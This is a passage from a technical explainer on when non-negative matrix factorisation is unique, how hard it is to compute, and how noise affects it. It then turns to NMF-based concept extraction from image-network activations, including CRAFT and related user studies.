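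Laurberg and colleagues give an example in which neither factor is separable. The rows of U are the six images that we placed on the sides of a triangle earlier:

(α, 1, 0), (1, α, 0), (1, 0, α), (α, 0, 1), (0, α, 1) and (0, 1, α), with 0 < α < 1.

When the parts were single pixels, the factorisation was unique for every α in this range. Here V is the transpose of U, so X has six images and six pixels.

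The points stop surrounding the circle when α exceeds 1/2. The weights of each point in the triangle add up to one, so part 1 has weight 1/3 at the centre of the circle. The circle touches the side where part 1 has weight 0, so part 1 has weight 2/3 at the opposite end of the circle. The two images that contain the most of part 1 give it weight 1/(1 + α), and the line between them cuts off the part 1 corner of the triangle. This line misses the circle or just touches it if 1/(1 + α) is at least 2/3, which means that α is at most 1/2.

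For α below 1/2, the hexagon formed by the six points contains the circle and touches it only at the midpoints of the triangle's three sides. A rotated triangle would touch the circle somewhere else and cut off part of the hexagon. Both factors are therefore sufficiently scattered, and the factorisation is unique.

At α = 1/2, the triangle and an upside-down copy of it form a six-pointed star, and the images are the six points where their sides cross. Both triangles contain all the images. To write down the second factorisation, we can use the matrix

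Q = ⅓ × the matrix with rows (−1, 2, 2), (2, −1, 2) and (2, 2, −1).

This matrix is its own inverse, so UV = (UQ)(QV). It turns the row (1, α, 0) into

⅓ · (2α − 1, 2 − α, 2 + 2α),

and it turns the other five rows into the same three numbers in different orders. Since V is the transpose of U, the columns of V change in the same way. Only 2α − 1 can be negative, so this second factorisation is valid exactly when α is at least 1/2. Laurberg and colleagues report four cases, which all match:

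| α | Largest weight of part 1 | The row (1, α, 0) after multiplying by Q | Unique? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | (−0.27, 0.63, 0.73) | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | (−0.13, 0.57, 0.87) | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | (0, 0.5, 1) | No |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | (0.13, 0.43, 1.13) | No |

At α = 0.5, we can see the ambiguity in the table itself. The first row of X is (1.25, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 1), and each later row is the previous one moved one pixel to the right, with the last entry moving round to the front. If we arrange the pixels and the images in two rings and shift both by one step, X stays the same. The parts do not:

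| Original parts | Alternative parts |
|---|---|
| (0.5, 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) |
| (0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5, 1) | (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1) |

Each alternative part is an original part moved one pixel to the left. Both sets fit the images exactly, so we have no reason from the data to prefer either.

These alternatives are not small adjustments of the original parts. Laurberg and colleagues note that, for every α in the example, enlarging or shrinking the original triangle is not enough to reach another solution. Someone who tried only slight changes to the original parts would find no other exact fit, and might wrongly conclude that the parts were unique. Gillis and Rajkó call a solution locally unique if there are no other solutions near it.

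At α = 0.3, the factorisation is unique although X contains no zeros (its smallest entry is 0.09). Every image contains two of the three parts and every pixel is bright in two of the three, so any image and any pixel share at least one part, which makes the corresponding entry of X positive. The zeros that uniqueness requires are all in the factors, so we cannot judge uniqueness by counting zeros in the data.

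### When only some parts are unique

In many data sets, some parts meet these conditions and others don't. Gillis and Rajkó extend the earlier result about the weights of a single part to a single part vector by transposing X, which swaps the roles of the factors. Suppose that r equals the rank of X. A part vector is the same, up to scale, in every exact factorisation of size r if some image shows that part alone and r − 1 linearly independent pixels are black in that image. Pixels are linearly independent here if their lists of brightness values in the r parts are linearly independent.

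We can sometimes use one unique part to establish the next. In one of Gillis and Rajkó's examples, four images each show one of these parts:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 | Pixel 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Part 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Part 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Part 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

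Part 1 is unique because the first three pixels are black in it and independent. Part 2 is black in only two pixels, one fewer than needed. But the images of parts 2, 3 and 4 are each black at some pixel where part 1 is bright, so no exact factorisation can use part 1 in them. These three images can therefore be factorised separately with three parts, for which two black pixels are enough. This makes part 2 unique, and repeating the step shows that parts 3 and 4 are unique too. Numbering the parts in this order also makes V strongly boundary close, so Laurberg and colleagues' theorem gives the same result.

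In a second example, pixel 6 is also black in part 2, and the last two images contain part 1 in addition to part 3 or part 4. Parts 1 and 2 are still unique, but parts 3 and 4 are not, because part 1 now appears in every image that contains either of them, so either can include some of part 1.

The support test also applies to individual parts. If a part's vector is the same in every exact factorisation, its support cannot contain the support of any other part vector.

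Gillis and Rajkó turned their results into an algorithm that lists the parts it can certify as unique. They also applied the single-part result to a collection of 9,394 documents and 19,528 words, with every r from 1 to 100, and certified every factorisation as unique. The certificate applies only to the approximation UV, because the original table has a rank of at least 800 and so has no exact factorisation with 100 parts. They computed the factors with the successive projection algorithm, which takes one factor directly from the data and so makes the other separable by construction. The result shows that many zeros are common in factorised text, but not that these topics are the only ones that describe the documents well.

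### How the conditions compare

The following table lists the conditions on one factor, stated for U, from strongest to weakest. Each condition implies the next. The last column gives three-part examples that meet the condition in that row but not the one above it.

| Condition on U | Condition on V that guarantees uniqueness | Example of U |
|---|---|---|
| Separable | Strongly boundary close | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) |
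| Sufficiently scattered | Sufficiently scattered | The six rows with α = 0.3 |
| Facet condition | Separable | The six rows with α = 0.7 |
| Strongly boundary close | Separable | (0, 2, 1), (0, 1, 2), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) |
| No nested supports | None in general | (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) |

When the condition on U is weaker, V has to satisfy more for the factorisation to be unique. If both factors meet only the facet condition, the factorisation may not be unique, as in the example with six images and six pixels at α = 0.7. With two parts, all five conditions are the same, because each means that U is separable.

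Each of the two main theorems covers cases that the other does not. If the weights are the six rows with α = 0.7 and the parts are single pixels, Laurberg and colleagues' theorem gives uniqueness, but the other theorem does not apply because the weights are not sufficiently scattered. If both factors use the six rows with α = 0.3, both are sufficiently scattered, but Laurberg and colleagues' theorem does not apply because neither is separable.

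Some unique factorisations don't satisfy either theorem. In another of Gillis and Rajkó's examples, scaled up here, there are four parts and six pixels, and each of the four images shows one part:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Image 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Image 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
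| Image 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The weights are separable, but each part is black in only two pixels. The facet condition and the sufficiently scattered condition both require three black pixels in each part. If V were strongly boundary close, its first part would also need three.

The factorisation is unique because no two of these images can share a part. In every image, pixels 1 and 4 have the same total brightness as pixels 2 and 5, and as pixels 3 and 6. When r equals the rank, any new parts are combinations of the images, so they have this property too. A part shared by images 1 and 2 would have to be black at pixels 1, 2 and 4. Pixels 1 and 4 would then sum to zero, so the other two pairs would too, and the part would be black everywhere. The same holds for any other two images. Each image therefore needs its own part, and since there are only four parts, they must be the images.

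Theorems from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern related problems and do not weaken the conditions for ordinary tables. Wang and Yuan's criterion, for instance, does not cover the six images and six pixels with α = 0.3, because neither factor is separable. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* (2025) studies tables with more than two indices, and *Nonnegative matrix factorizations and related compositional models* (2025) analyses grain sizes in sediments. Both still rely on separability and the sufficiently scattered condition. They also use the latter in minimum-volume factorisation, which adds a criterion for choosing among exact fits.

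*Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) gives conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, but for a different problem, non-negative affine autoencoding, which neuroscientists have used to model neural data. According to the paper, earlier identifiability results for matrix factorisation gave conditions that were either necessary or sufficient, but not both, though that claim overlooks the case of two parts.

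For ordinary NMF with three or more parts, a factorisation can pass the support test and still fail every sufficient condition in the table. If there are only three or four parts, we can find out whether the factorisation is unique by computing the whole set of exact factorisations. Gillis and Rajkó describe programs that chemists have developed to do this. For five or more parts, Gillis and Rajkó mention only a method that samples from the set.

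## Computing the factorisation, and what noise does to it

Even when a table has only one exact factorisation, a program still has to find it. Vavasis (2007) proved in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization* that exact NMF is NP-hard, even when r equals the rank of X. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve such problems quickly in every case.

### Why the search is hard

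Vavasis used the same geometric picture as Donoho and Stodden, with a shape that has r corners and must fit between the data and an outer boundary. The building block of the proof is a square containing four points, arranged so that exactly two triangles fit. Written as an NMF problem, it has four images, four pixels and three parts:

| Image | Weights on (0, 1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1, 0), (2, 0, 1, 1) | Weights on (1, 0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1, 1) |
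|---|---|---|
| (0, 4, 2, 2) | 2, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 2 |
| (4, 0, 2, 2) | 0, 0, 2 | 2, 2, 0 |
| (2, 2, 1, 3) | 2, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 1 |
| (2, 2, 3, 1) | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |

No other set of three parts works, so the block acts as a switch with two settings. Vavasis used one switch for each variable in 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once. The resulting table has an exact factorisation only if the conditions can all be met. A fast method for exact NMF would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

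The same block shows how an iterative program can get stuck. If we add a fifth image, (1, 0, 0, 1), only the second set of parts can reproduce it, so the factorisation becomes unique. But if the fifth image is faint enough, the error has a local minimum close to the first set. Every route from there to the second set passes through parts that fit the first four images worse, and the improved fit to the faint image is too small to make up for that. A program that improves its answer in small steps, as the multiplicative updates do, can stay there. *Sparse and Unique Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Through Data Preprocessing* says that NMF problems typically have many local minima.

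*A universality theorem for nonnegative matrix factorizations* (2016) proves that exact NMF is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It corrects several well-known references that credit Vavasis with proving the problem NP-complete, which would also mean that a proposed solution can always be checked quickly.

### A small number of parts

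These results allow r to grow with the table. Arora, Ge, Kannan and Moitra, in *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, showed that exact NMF takes only polynomial time if r is fixed. They reduced it to a system of polynomial inequalities whose number of unknowns depends on r alone. When r equals the table's rank, 2r² unknowns are enough, and the running time is about np raised to a power of order r².

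This is still far too slow in practice. *Conic-Optimization Based Algorithms for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) puts the number of operations at about 7 × 10¹⁰ for a 4 by 4 table with three parts, and 2 × 10²² for a 5 by 5 table with four. Arora and colleagues also showed that the exponent in the running time must grow at least in proportion to r, unless 3-SAT can be solved faster than most researchers think.

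Finding the best approximation is harder than finding an exact factorisation. A table of rank 2 always has an exact factorisation with two parts, which is easy to compute. But *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Vandaele, 2026) proves that finding the two parts with the smallest squared error is NP-hard for tables in general. The standard algorithms are guaranteed at best to reach a stationary point.

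### Finding parts among the data

Separability makes a factorisation much easier to compute. Arora and colleagues proved that if an exact factorisation with separable parts exists, an algorithm can find one in time polynomial in n, p and r. They did not need the facet condition, which matters for uniqueness but not for finding a factorisation.

Separable weights are the simplest case, because the parts are then among the rows of X, up to scale. A row is a multiple of a single part exactly when no sum of the other rows, with non-negative multipliers, reproduces it (leaving out rows that are multiples of it). We can test each row by solving a linear program, which computers do efficiently. However, Gillis and Vavasis (2012), in *Fast and Robust Recursive Algorithms for Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, note that Arora and colleagues' method requires n linear programs with about n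 unknowns each, which is impractical for a satellite image with a million locations.

The successive projection algorithm is much faster. It starts by rescaling the images so that their entries all add up to the same total, and then works as follows:

1. Choose the longest row u, meaning the one with the largest sum of squares.
2. Replace every row x with x − (x·u / ‖u‖²)u, which removes everything in the direction of u.
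3. Repeat both steps until r rows have been chosen. The original images in those rows are the parts.

Gillis and Vavasis proved that this method recovers the parts if the weights are separable and the parts are linearly independent. A weighted average of several vectors is shorter than the longest of them, so the longest row must be a part. Step 2 sets that part to zero and leaves the weights of the others unchanged, so the same reasoning applies in the next round.

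In the following example, images A, B and C each show one part. Image D is the average of A and B, and E is the average of B and C.

| Image | Length at the start | After removing A | Length | After removing B | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0, 12, 0) | **12** | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B = (8, 4, 0) | 8.94 | (8, 0, 0) | **8** | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| C = (6, 2, 4) | 7.48 | (6, 0, 4) | 7.21 | (0, 0, 4) | **4** |
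| D = (4, 8, 0) | 8.94 | (4, 0, 0) | 4 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| E = (7, 3, 2) | 7.87 | (7, 0, 2) | 7.28 | (0, 0, 2) | 2 |

The algorithm chooses A, then B, then C, and nothing remains. The projections are essential because C is the shortest image at the start, so taking the three longest images would give A, B and D.

The successive projection algorithm finds the right parts here only because each part appears alone in an image. It always returns images from the data set, so it is correct only if the weights are separable. The factorisation is not unique, since A is bright only at a pixel where B and C are also bright, and the three single pixels, used as parts, also reproduce all five images. A program that only fits the data could return either set of parts.

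If the parts are separable instead, we can apply the same steps to the columns of X:

| Separable factor | Apply the algorithm to | What it finds | Factor recovered directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights U | Rows | An image that shows only one part | Parts V |
| Parts V | Columns | A pixel that belongs to only one part | Weights U |

For text, Gillis and Vavasis describe the first case as each topic having a "pure" document and the second as each topic having a "pure" word. In both cases, a least-squares fit with non-negative entries then gives the other factor, which is an easy problem. The recovered factor must have rank r, which is why the algorithm stopped before finding 16 parts in the Swimmer images.

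### Taking the smallest cone

Minimum-volume factorisation replaces the strong assumption of separability with a weaker one. It selects the smallest cone that contains the data, so the parts no longer need zeros to keep the cone from growing.

For r = 3, the comparison of areas that we used for plain NMF shows why sufficiently scattered weights are then enough. No triangle around the scattered images has a smaller area than the true triangle of parts (again drawn as equilateral), and the second requirement of the scattered condition rules out any other triangle of the same area. Plain NMF also needed scattered pixels to put an upper limit on the new triangle's area, but here the criterion itself provides that limit.

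For example, the parts (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2), with the six rows at α = 0.3 as weights, give (2.3, 1.6, 1.3) as the first image. No part has a zero, so plain NMF is not unique, and single pixels fit the images equally well. But the triangle formed by the true parts has one sixteenth of the area of the triangle formed by the single pixels, and no smaller triangle contains the six images.

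Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos proved a general theorem of this kind. Their criterion is to minimise det(VVᵀ), a measure of volume, over all factorisations X = UV in which U has no negative entries and each column of U adds up to one. Suppose that

- X = U₀V₀, where U₀ and V₀ are the true factors,
- X and V₀ both have rank r, and
- U₀ is sufficiently scattered.

Then every solution has the true parts and weights, up to order and scale. V₀ may have negative entries and needs no zeros.

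The proof is short. Any other solution has the form U = U₀A and V = A⁻¹V₀ for some invertible matrix A, so its volume is det(V₀V₀ᵀ) / det(A)². Each column of U and U₀ sums to one, so each column of A does too. Since U has no negative entries, each column of A lies in the dual of the cone of the images' weights. That cone contains the ice-cream cone C, so its dual lies inside C*, where no vector is longer than the sum of its entries. Each column of A therefore has length at most 1. The absolute value of a determinant is at most the product of the column lengths, so |det(A)| is at most 1 and the new volume is at least the true one. If the two volumes are equal, A must be orthogonal, and the second requirement makes it a permutation.

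Earlier versions of the theorem required each image's weights, rather than each column of U, to add up to one. Many data sets violate this requirement, and although we can sometimes enforce it by rescaling the images, Fu and colleagues warn that this may amplify noise. The condition on the columns of U, by contrast, only fixes the scale of the parts.

The smallest cone is the right one only if the weights are scattered. For the images (5, 3, 2), (2, 5, 3) and (3, 2, 5), minimum-volume factorisation returns the images themselves as the parts, which is wrong if the true parts are single pixels. The minimisation problem is also non-convex, so a program may fail to find the minimum.

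### What small errors do to the parts

Laurberg and colleagues proved that when a factorisation X = UV is unique, small enough errors in the table change the best-fitting factors only slightly. For any accuracy we choose, there is a positive number δ such that if the total error in the table is below δ, the factors with the smallest squared error match U and V to that accuracy, up to order and scale.

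The theorem gives no value for δ, which can be tiny. For example, it is tiny for the six images at α = 0.99, because a very different set of parts fits them almost exactly. The theorem also concerns the best approximation, which Vandaele showed is hard to compute.

In an experiment, Laurberg and colleagues used pictures of a man, a dog and the sun as the parts, and all seven combinations of one or more of them as the images. Both factors are separable, so the exact factorisation is unique. They then either added random noise to every pixel or reduced the brightness only where the man and the dog overlap, because in a real photograph one object hides the other and their brightnesses don't add together. For each table, they ran Lee and Seung's squared-error updates from 100 starting points and kept the best fit.

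Small errors of either kind did little harm. As the random noise grew, the parts gradually became noisier but were still the man, the dog and the sun. With the overlap error, the parts changed abruptly once the size of the error (the square root of its sum of squares) passed 2.5. They became the man without the overlap, the dog without the overlap, and the overlap itself, leaving no separate part for the sun.

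Laurberg and colleagues explain that random noise spreads over many dimensions, while the overlap error lies in only one. The overlap error changes the same pixels in the same way whenever the man and the dog appear together, so it looks like another part. So even when the overall error is low, the factorisation can find the wrong parts if the error has a pattern.

Replacing zeros with small positive numbers can also allow exact solutions that are far from the original. Laurberg and colleagues took the example with six images and six pixels at α = 0.3 and added the same amount to every entry of both factors. When they added 0.01 or 0.05, every exact solution was still close to the original. At 0.1 the corners of the triangle could lie almost anywhere on the outer boundary, and at 0.15 they could lie anywhere on it.

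### Error bounds

The error of the successive projection algorithm has a known bound. Let ε be the length of the largest error in any image, and let σ be the smallest singular value of V, which is close to zero when one part is nearly a combination of the others. Let κ be the length of the longest part divided by σ. If ε is at most a constant times σ / (√r·κ²), the error in each recovered part is at most a constant times εκ².

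The κ² factor matters when the parts are similar, because κ is then large. At κ = 10, the bound allows an error of the order of 100ε. Barbarino and Gillis (2024), in *On the Robustness of the Successive Projection Algorithm*, proved that the error can grow this fast when r is at least 3, by constructing tables for which it does so at the second step. Running the algorithm once, using the result to transform the data, and running it again reduces the factor from κ² to κ. Outliers are a separate problem, because the algorithm chooses the longest row and so may select a single corrupted image as a part.

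For minimum-volume factorisation, the effect of noise was an open question until Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025), in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, gave the first general guarantee. They require the cone of the images' weights to contain a larger region than the ice-cream cone:

{x ≥ 0 : x₁ + … + x_r ≥ s·‖x‖}, with 1 ≤ s < √(r − 1) for r > 2.

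At s = √(r − 1) this region is the ice-cream cone. As s falls, the region grows, and at s = 1 it is the whole orthant, so the weights must be separable.

The theorem assumes that V has rank r, that the weights of each image add up to one, and that no image has an error longer than ε. It takes the smallest-volume parts that reproduce every image to within ε, and guarantees that they are close to the true parts if

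ε ≤ c·σ·(min(t, √2) − 1)²·t² / (s²·r^4.5), where t = √(r − s²)

and c is a constant. The possible error in the parts then grows with the square root of ε. If s is very close to 1, a second theorem gives an error that grows in proportion to ε, plus a term that depends on how far s is from 1.

With the six images on the sides of a triangle, we can calculate the smallest s for each α and see how the limit on ε changes if V stays the same:

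| α | Smallest s | Noise the theorem allows, relative to α = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1.27 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | None |

When s reaches √(r − 1), t is 1 and the limit on ε is zero. This zero limit reflects a real weakness of the ordinary condition. At α = 0.49 the six images are still sufficiently scattered, but the upside-down triangle that fits exactly at α = 0.5 almost fits them. It has the same area as the true triangle, so we can't choose between the two by volume once we tolerate errors of that size. Barbarino and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, for any positive noise level, some tables satisfy the ordinary condition but have a minimum-volume solution far from the truth.

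The bound is hard to use on real data because we don't know s or σ for the true factors, and the paper gives no value for c. The factor r^4.5 is about 40 million for Lee and Seung's 49 parts. This is a worst-case guarantee, so minimum-volume factorisation may tolerate much more noise than the bound allows, but we can't tell from the theorem when it will.

### Choosing the number of parts

All of these guarantees assume that we know r. A small example shows what goes wrong if we don't. The three parts are single pixels, and the images are (2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 2). Both factors are separable, so the factorisation with r = 3 is unique.

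| r | Best parts | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1, 1) | 5 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | The three single pixels | 0 |
| 4 | Many sets, such as the three single pixels and (0, 1, 1) | 0 |

With r = 2, the best fit merges the second and third parts, even though each also appears alone. With r = 4, the combination (0, 1, 1) can become a fourth part. We can then build the last image from this part, from the two single pixels, or from any mixture of these two options.

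Setting r too high can also split a part. Any part that covers several pixels can be divided into two pieces that each keep its weights. For example, (0, 1, 3, 1) can become (0, 1, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Even a single-pixel part can be listed twice, with its weights split between the copies in any proportion. So the factorisation is never unique once r exceeds the smallest number of parts that fits exactly.

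That smallest number is the non-negative rank, and Vavasis's result implies that computing it is NP-hard too. The rank may also differ from the number of real objects. In Laurberg and colleagues' pictures of a sun, a man and a dog, if the overlap between the man and the dog is no brighter than the rest of them, an exact fit needs four parts for the three objects: the sun, the overlap, the rest of the man and the rest of the dog.

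With noisy data, the fitting error alone can't determine r, the number of parts, because the smallest possible error never rises as r increases. According to Gillis and Luce, people usually find a suitable r by trial and error, and for noisy separable data the user has to supply either r or the noise level.

If we know the noise level, the successive projection algorithm can stop when the remaining rows are all shorter than some threshold, as Gillis and Vavasis suggest. In the five-image example, the chosen rows have lengths 12, 8 and 4, and then nothing is left. Any threshold below 4 gives the correct r = 3, but a threshold of 5 would miss part C. The method therefore can't distinguish a weak part from noise of the same size.

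Gillis and Luce propose a linear program that considers all the images at once. It gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and keeps the scores low while still allowing the chosen images to reproduce the table to within the noise level. The number of high scores is the estimate of r. They prove that this recovers the parts if the noise is small enough, the parts are well separated, and no other image is almost identical to a pure one. Unlike in the earlier method they improved on, the noise limit doesn't shrink as r grows. However, the program has n² unknowns, or nearly six million for the 2,429 CBCL faces, and the user has to know roughly how much of the data is noise.

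## Factorising the activations of image networks

Most work that applies NMF to image networks uses convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network applies the same set of neurons, called channels, at every position of a coarse grid over the image. In ResNet50, a widely used network, the last such layer turns a standard photograph into a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 channels, and a ReLU keeps every output at zero or above. NMF takes a table as input, so we have to decide whether each row is a single position or a summary of a whole image or crop. In all the methods below, the columns of X are channels, so a part vector is a pattern over channels.

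### Positions as rows

In *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) collected images with a common subject, stacked the positions of all the images into one table with a row for each position, and factorised it with Lee and Seung's multiplicative updates. Each position has a weight for every part, so the weights of one part form a heat map showing where the part occurs in each image. They knew of no earlier work that had applied NMF to the activations of a trained network.

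In photographs of a gymnast, a single part covered most of her body. With r = 2, her midsection separated from her limbs. With r = 3, her arms separated from her legs, and with r = 4, the beam became a separate part. Collins and colleagues also compared the heat maps with hand-drawn outlines, scoring each match by the area both covered divided by the area either covered. For cows with r = 3, the scores were 41% for the head, 59% for the neck and torso, and 22% for the legs. A method trained with annotated parts scored 42%, 61% and 31%. The gap was wider for the heads of horses, where the heat maps scored 29% and the trained method 47%.

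So the parts can match things that people name, but the match depends on r. For motorbikes with r = 3, one part covered the top of the wheels and another the bottom. Collins and colleagues made no claim about uniqueness. They relied on Lee and Seung's argument about adding without subtracting to explain why the parts are easy to interpret.

Also in 2018, Olah and colleagues used NMF in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* to sort the neurons active in an image into a few groups for an interactive display. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) discusses that display and proposes another method, ICE. ICE again uses positions as the rows of the matrix, but takes them from images of a single class.

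"Invertible" means we can go back from the weights to the activations. Zhang and colleagues replaced the activations with UV, ran the rest of the network on UV, and checked whether the answer stayed the same. They tested this on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on 200 bird species, with r from 5 to 50. Principal component analysis preserved the answers best. NMF came close but fell behind as r grew, and k-means clustering, a form of vector quantisation, did worst. Zhang and colleagues claim in their abstract that NMF has superior fidelity, but these measurements do not support that claim.

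They also asked people to match a highlighted region to one of five parts and to describe each part in a word or two. They report that the NMF parts were the most interpretable. They do not discuss uniqueness when describing the method.

### CRAFT step by step

CRAFT, which Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, introduced, uses crops as rows. To explain how a network recognises chain saws, for example, it works as follows:

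1. Choose a layer whose outputs are never negative.
2. Collect the images that the network classifies as chain saws, whether or not it is right.
3. Cut random crops from these images, enlarge them to the normal input size, and run them through the network.
4. Average each channel over all positions of the grid, so that each crop gives one row of X.
5. Factorise X by minimising the squared error, with r = 25.
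6. For each part, display the crops with the largest weights, so that a person can judge what they have in common.
7. Measure how much each part affects the network's output.

For chain saws, the most important parts seemed to show the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

Step 2 uses the network's predictions instead of the true labels because the aim is to explain the network, including its mistakes. Step 3 uses crops, whereas an earlier method called ACE cut out irregular segments and filled the rest of the frame with a fixed value, which can itself affect the activations. Crops are less likely to cause this problem because many networks are trained on them.

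Fel and colleagues also objected that ICE treats grass at the bottom of an image and grass at the top as different concepts. This does not follow from the way ICE builds its table, because the rows do not record position. Two patches of grass with the same channel values can have the same weights wherever they are.

The averaging in step 4 affects uniqueness. An average lies inside the cone of the vectors that went into it, so any cone of parts that contains all the positions also contains their averages. However, a cone that contains the averages may not contain all the positions. For exact factorisations of a given size, averaging can therefore allow new sets of parts, but it cannot rule any out.

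To analyse a new image, CRAFT keeps V fixed and looks for the non-negative weights that best reproduce the image's activations. It can also calculate how each weight would change if we changed the pixels, which gives a separate heat map for each part. In one example, the network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential parts were "dirt", which is common in images of the shovel class, and "ski pants", which people often wear when shovelling snow.

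Some parts show no clear theme. For these, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the largest weight on the part and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged the different features.

### How much a part matters

A part can be common in the activations and still have no effect on the answer. To measure the effect, CRAFT multiplies the weight of each part by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations from the altered weights, and passes them through the rest of the network. If Y is the resulting class score and Mₐ is the random multiplier for part a, the part's total Sobol index is

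Sₐ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except Mₐ)] / Var(Y).

We fix all the other multipliers, let Mₐ vary, and measure the variance of the score. We average this variance over many settings of the other multipliers, then divide by the score's variance when all the multipliers vary.

If the score is 3M₁ + M₂, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If the score is M₁M₂, each part matters only when the other is present, and both indices are 4/7. They add up to more than 1 because the interaction is counted in both indices.

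Fel and colleagues tested Sobol indices by removing parts from the activations in order of importance. The class score fell faster when they ranked the parts by Sobol indices than when they used an older measure based on the slope of the score.

The calculation is simpler for the layer just before the output. The class score there is a weighted sum of the channels, so each part contributes its weight times a fixed number. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that several standard measures give the best possible order for removing or restoring parts at this layer.

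Their theorem assumes the parts are given, but different exact factorisations can assign importance differently. For example, suppose the table with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) holds the activations of two images in two channels, and the class score is twice the first channel minus the second. The first image then scores 6.

| Parts | Contributions to the score of 6 | Sobol indices |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 10 and −4 | 0.86 and 0.14 |
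| (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 6 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

If we used the single channels as parts, we would report one part in favour of the class and one against it, but with the other pair we would report that only one part matters. Both factorisations reproduce the activations and the score exactly, so we cannot choose between them by testing the network's output on UV.

The same caution applies to summaries built from importance scores. Fel and colleagues (2023) drew a "strategic cluster graph", a map that places images close together if the same parts matter for them. For lemons, the texture of the peel was the dominant part in 90% of the images. When the dominant part was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time. The map also helped explain why the network classified an orange as a lemon, since the two share a peel texture. A different set of parts that fits equally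 well could produce a different map.

### Do the parts help people predict the network?

Researchers began extracting parts because ordinary heat maps show which pixels affected an answer but not what the network detected there. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports user tests in which these maps were enough to spot biases in simple cases but of little use in complex ones.

Fel and colleagues ran the same kind of test on CRAFT. In each round, participants recruited online studied five images, each shown with the network's answer and an explanation, and then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without explanations. Each person did three rounds and saw only one type of explanation. The CRAFT and ACE groups had 22 to 32 people each. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over the three rounds.

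| Task | No explanation | Best ordinary heat map | ACE | CRAFT, parts only | CRAFT, parts and heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62 | 82 | 71 | 85 | 94 |
| Types of leaf | 75 | 85 | 79 | 85 | 86 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60 | 60 | 47 | 53 | 52 |

In the husky task, which used a network with a known bias, CRAFT helped people a great deal to work out what the network was doing. In the leaves task, CRAFT beat the best heat map by one point, which is a small difference for groups of this size. In the foxes task, which involved understanding complex failures, people did worse with CRAFT than with no explanation.

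These results apply to CRAFT as a whole. It differs from ACE in using crops instead of segments, NMF instead of clustering, and Sobol indices instead of slopes, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from NMF. The experiment also didn't include a second factorisation that fits equally well, so we don't know whether other parts would have helped people just as much.

In a separate study, 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people looked at sets of five crops from one class and tried to pick the one that belonged to a different part. The experts were right 70% of the time and the others 61%, compared with 20% for guessing, so the crops for a part usually look alike. With the finer parts from an earlier layer, the figures rose to 75% and 67%, although the increase for experts could be due to chance.

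### Comparing NMF with other methods

In their 2023 work, Fel and colleagues also compared NMF with principal component analysis and k-means. Using ten ImageNet classes, they applied all three methods to the layer before the output in EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2. The figures are given in that order.

| Measure | Principal component analysis | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.60, 0.54, 0.73 | 0.72, 0.66, 0.84 | 0.63, 0.57, 0.75 |
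| Share of weights that are zero | 0, 0, 0 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.68, 0.44, 0.64 |
| Instability | 0.41, 0.38, 0.43 | 0.07, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.17, 0.14, 0.16 |

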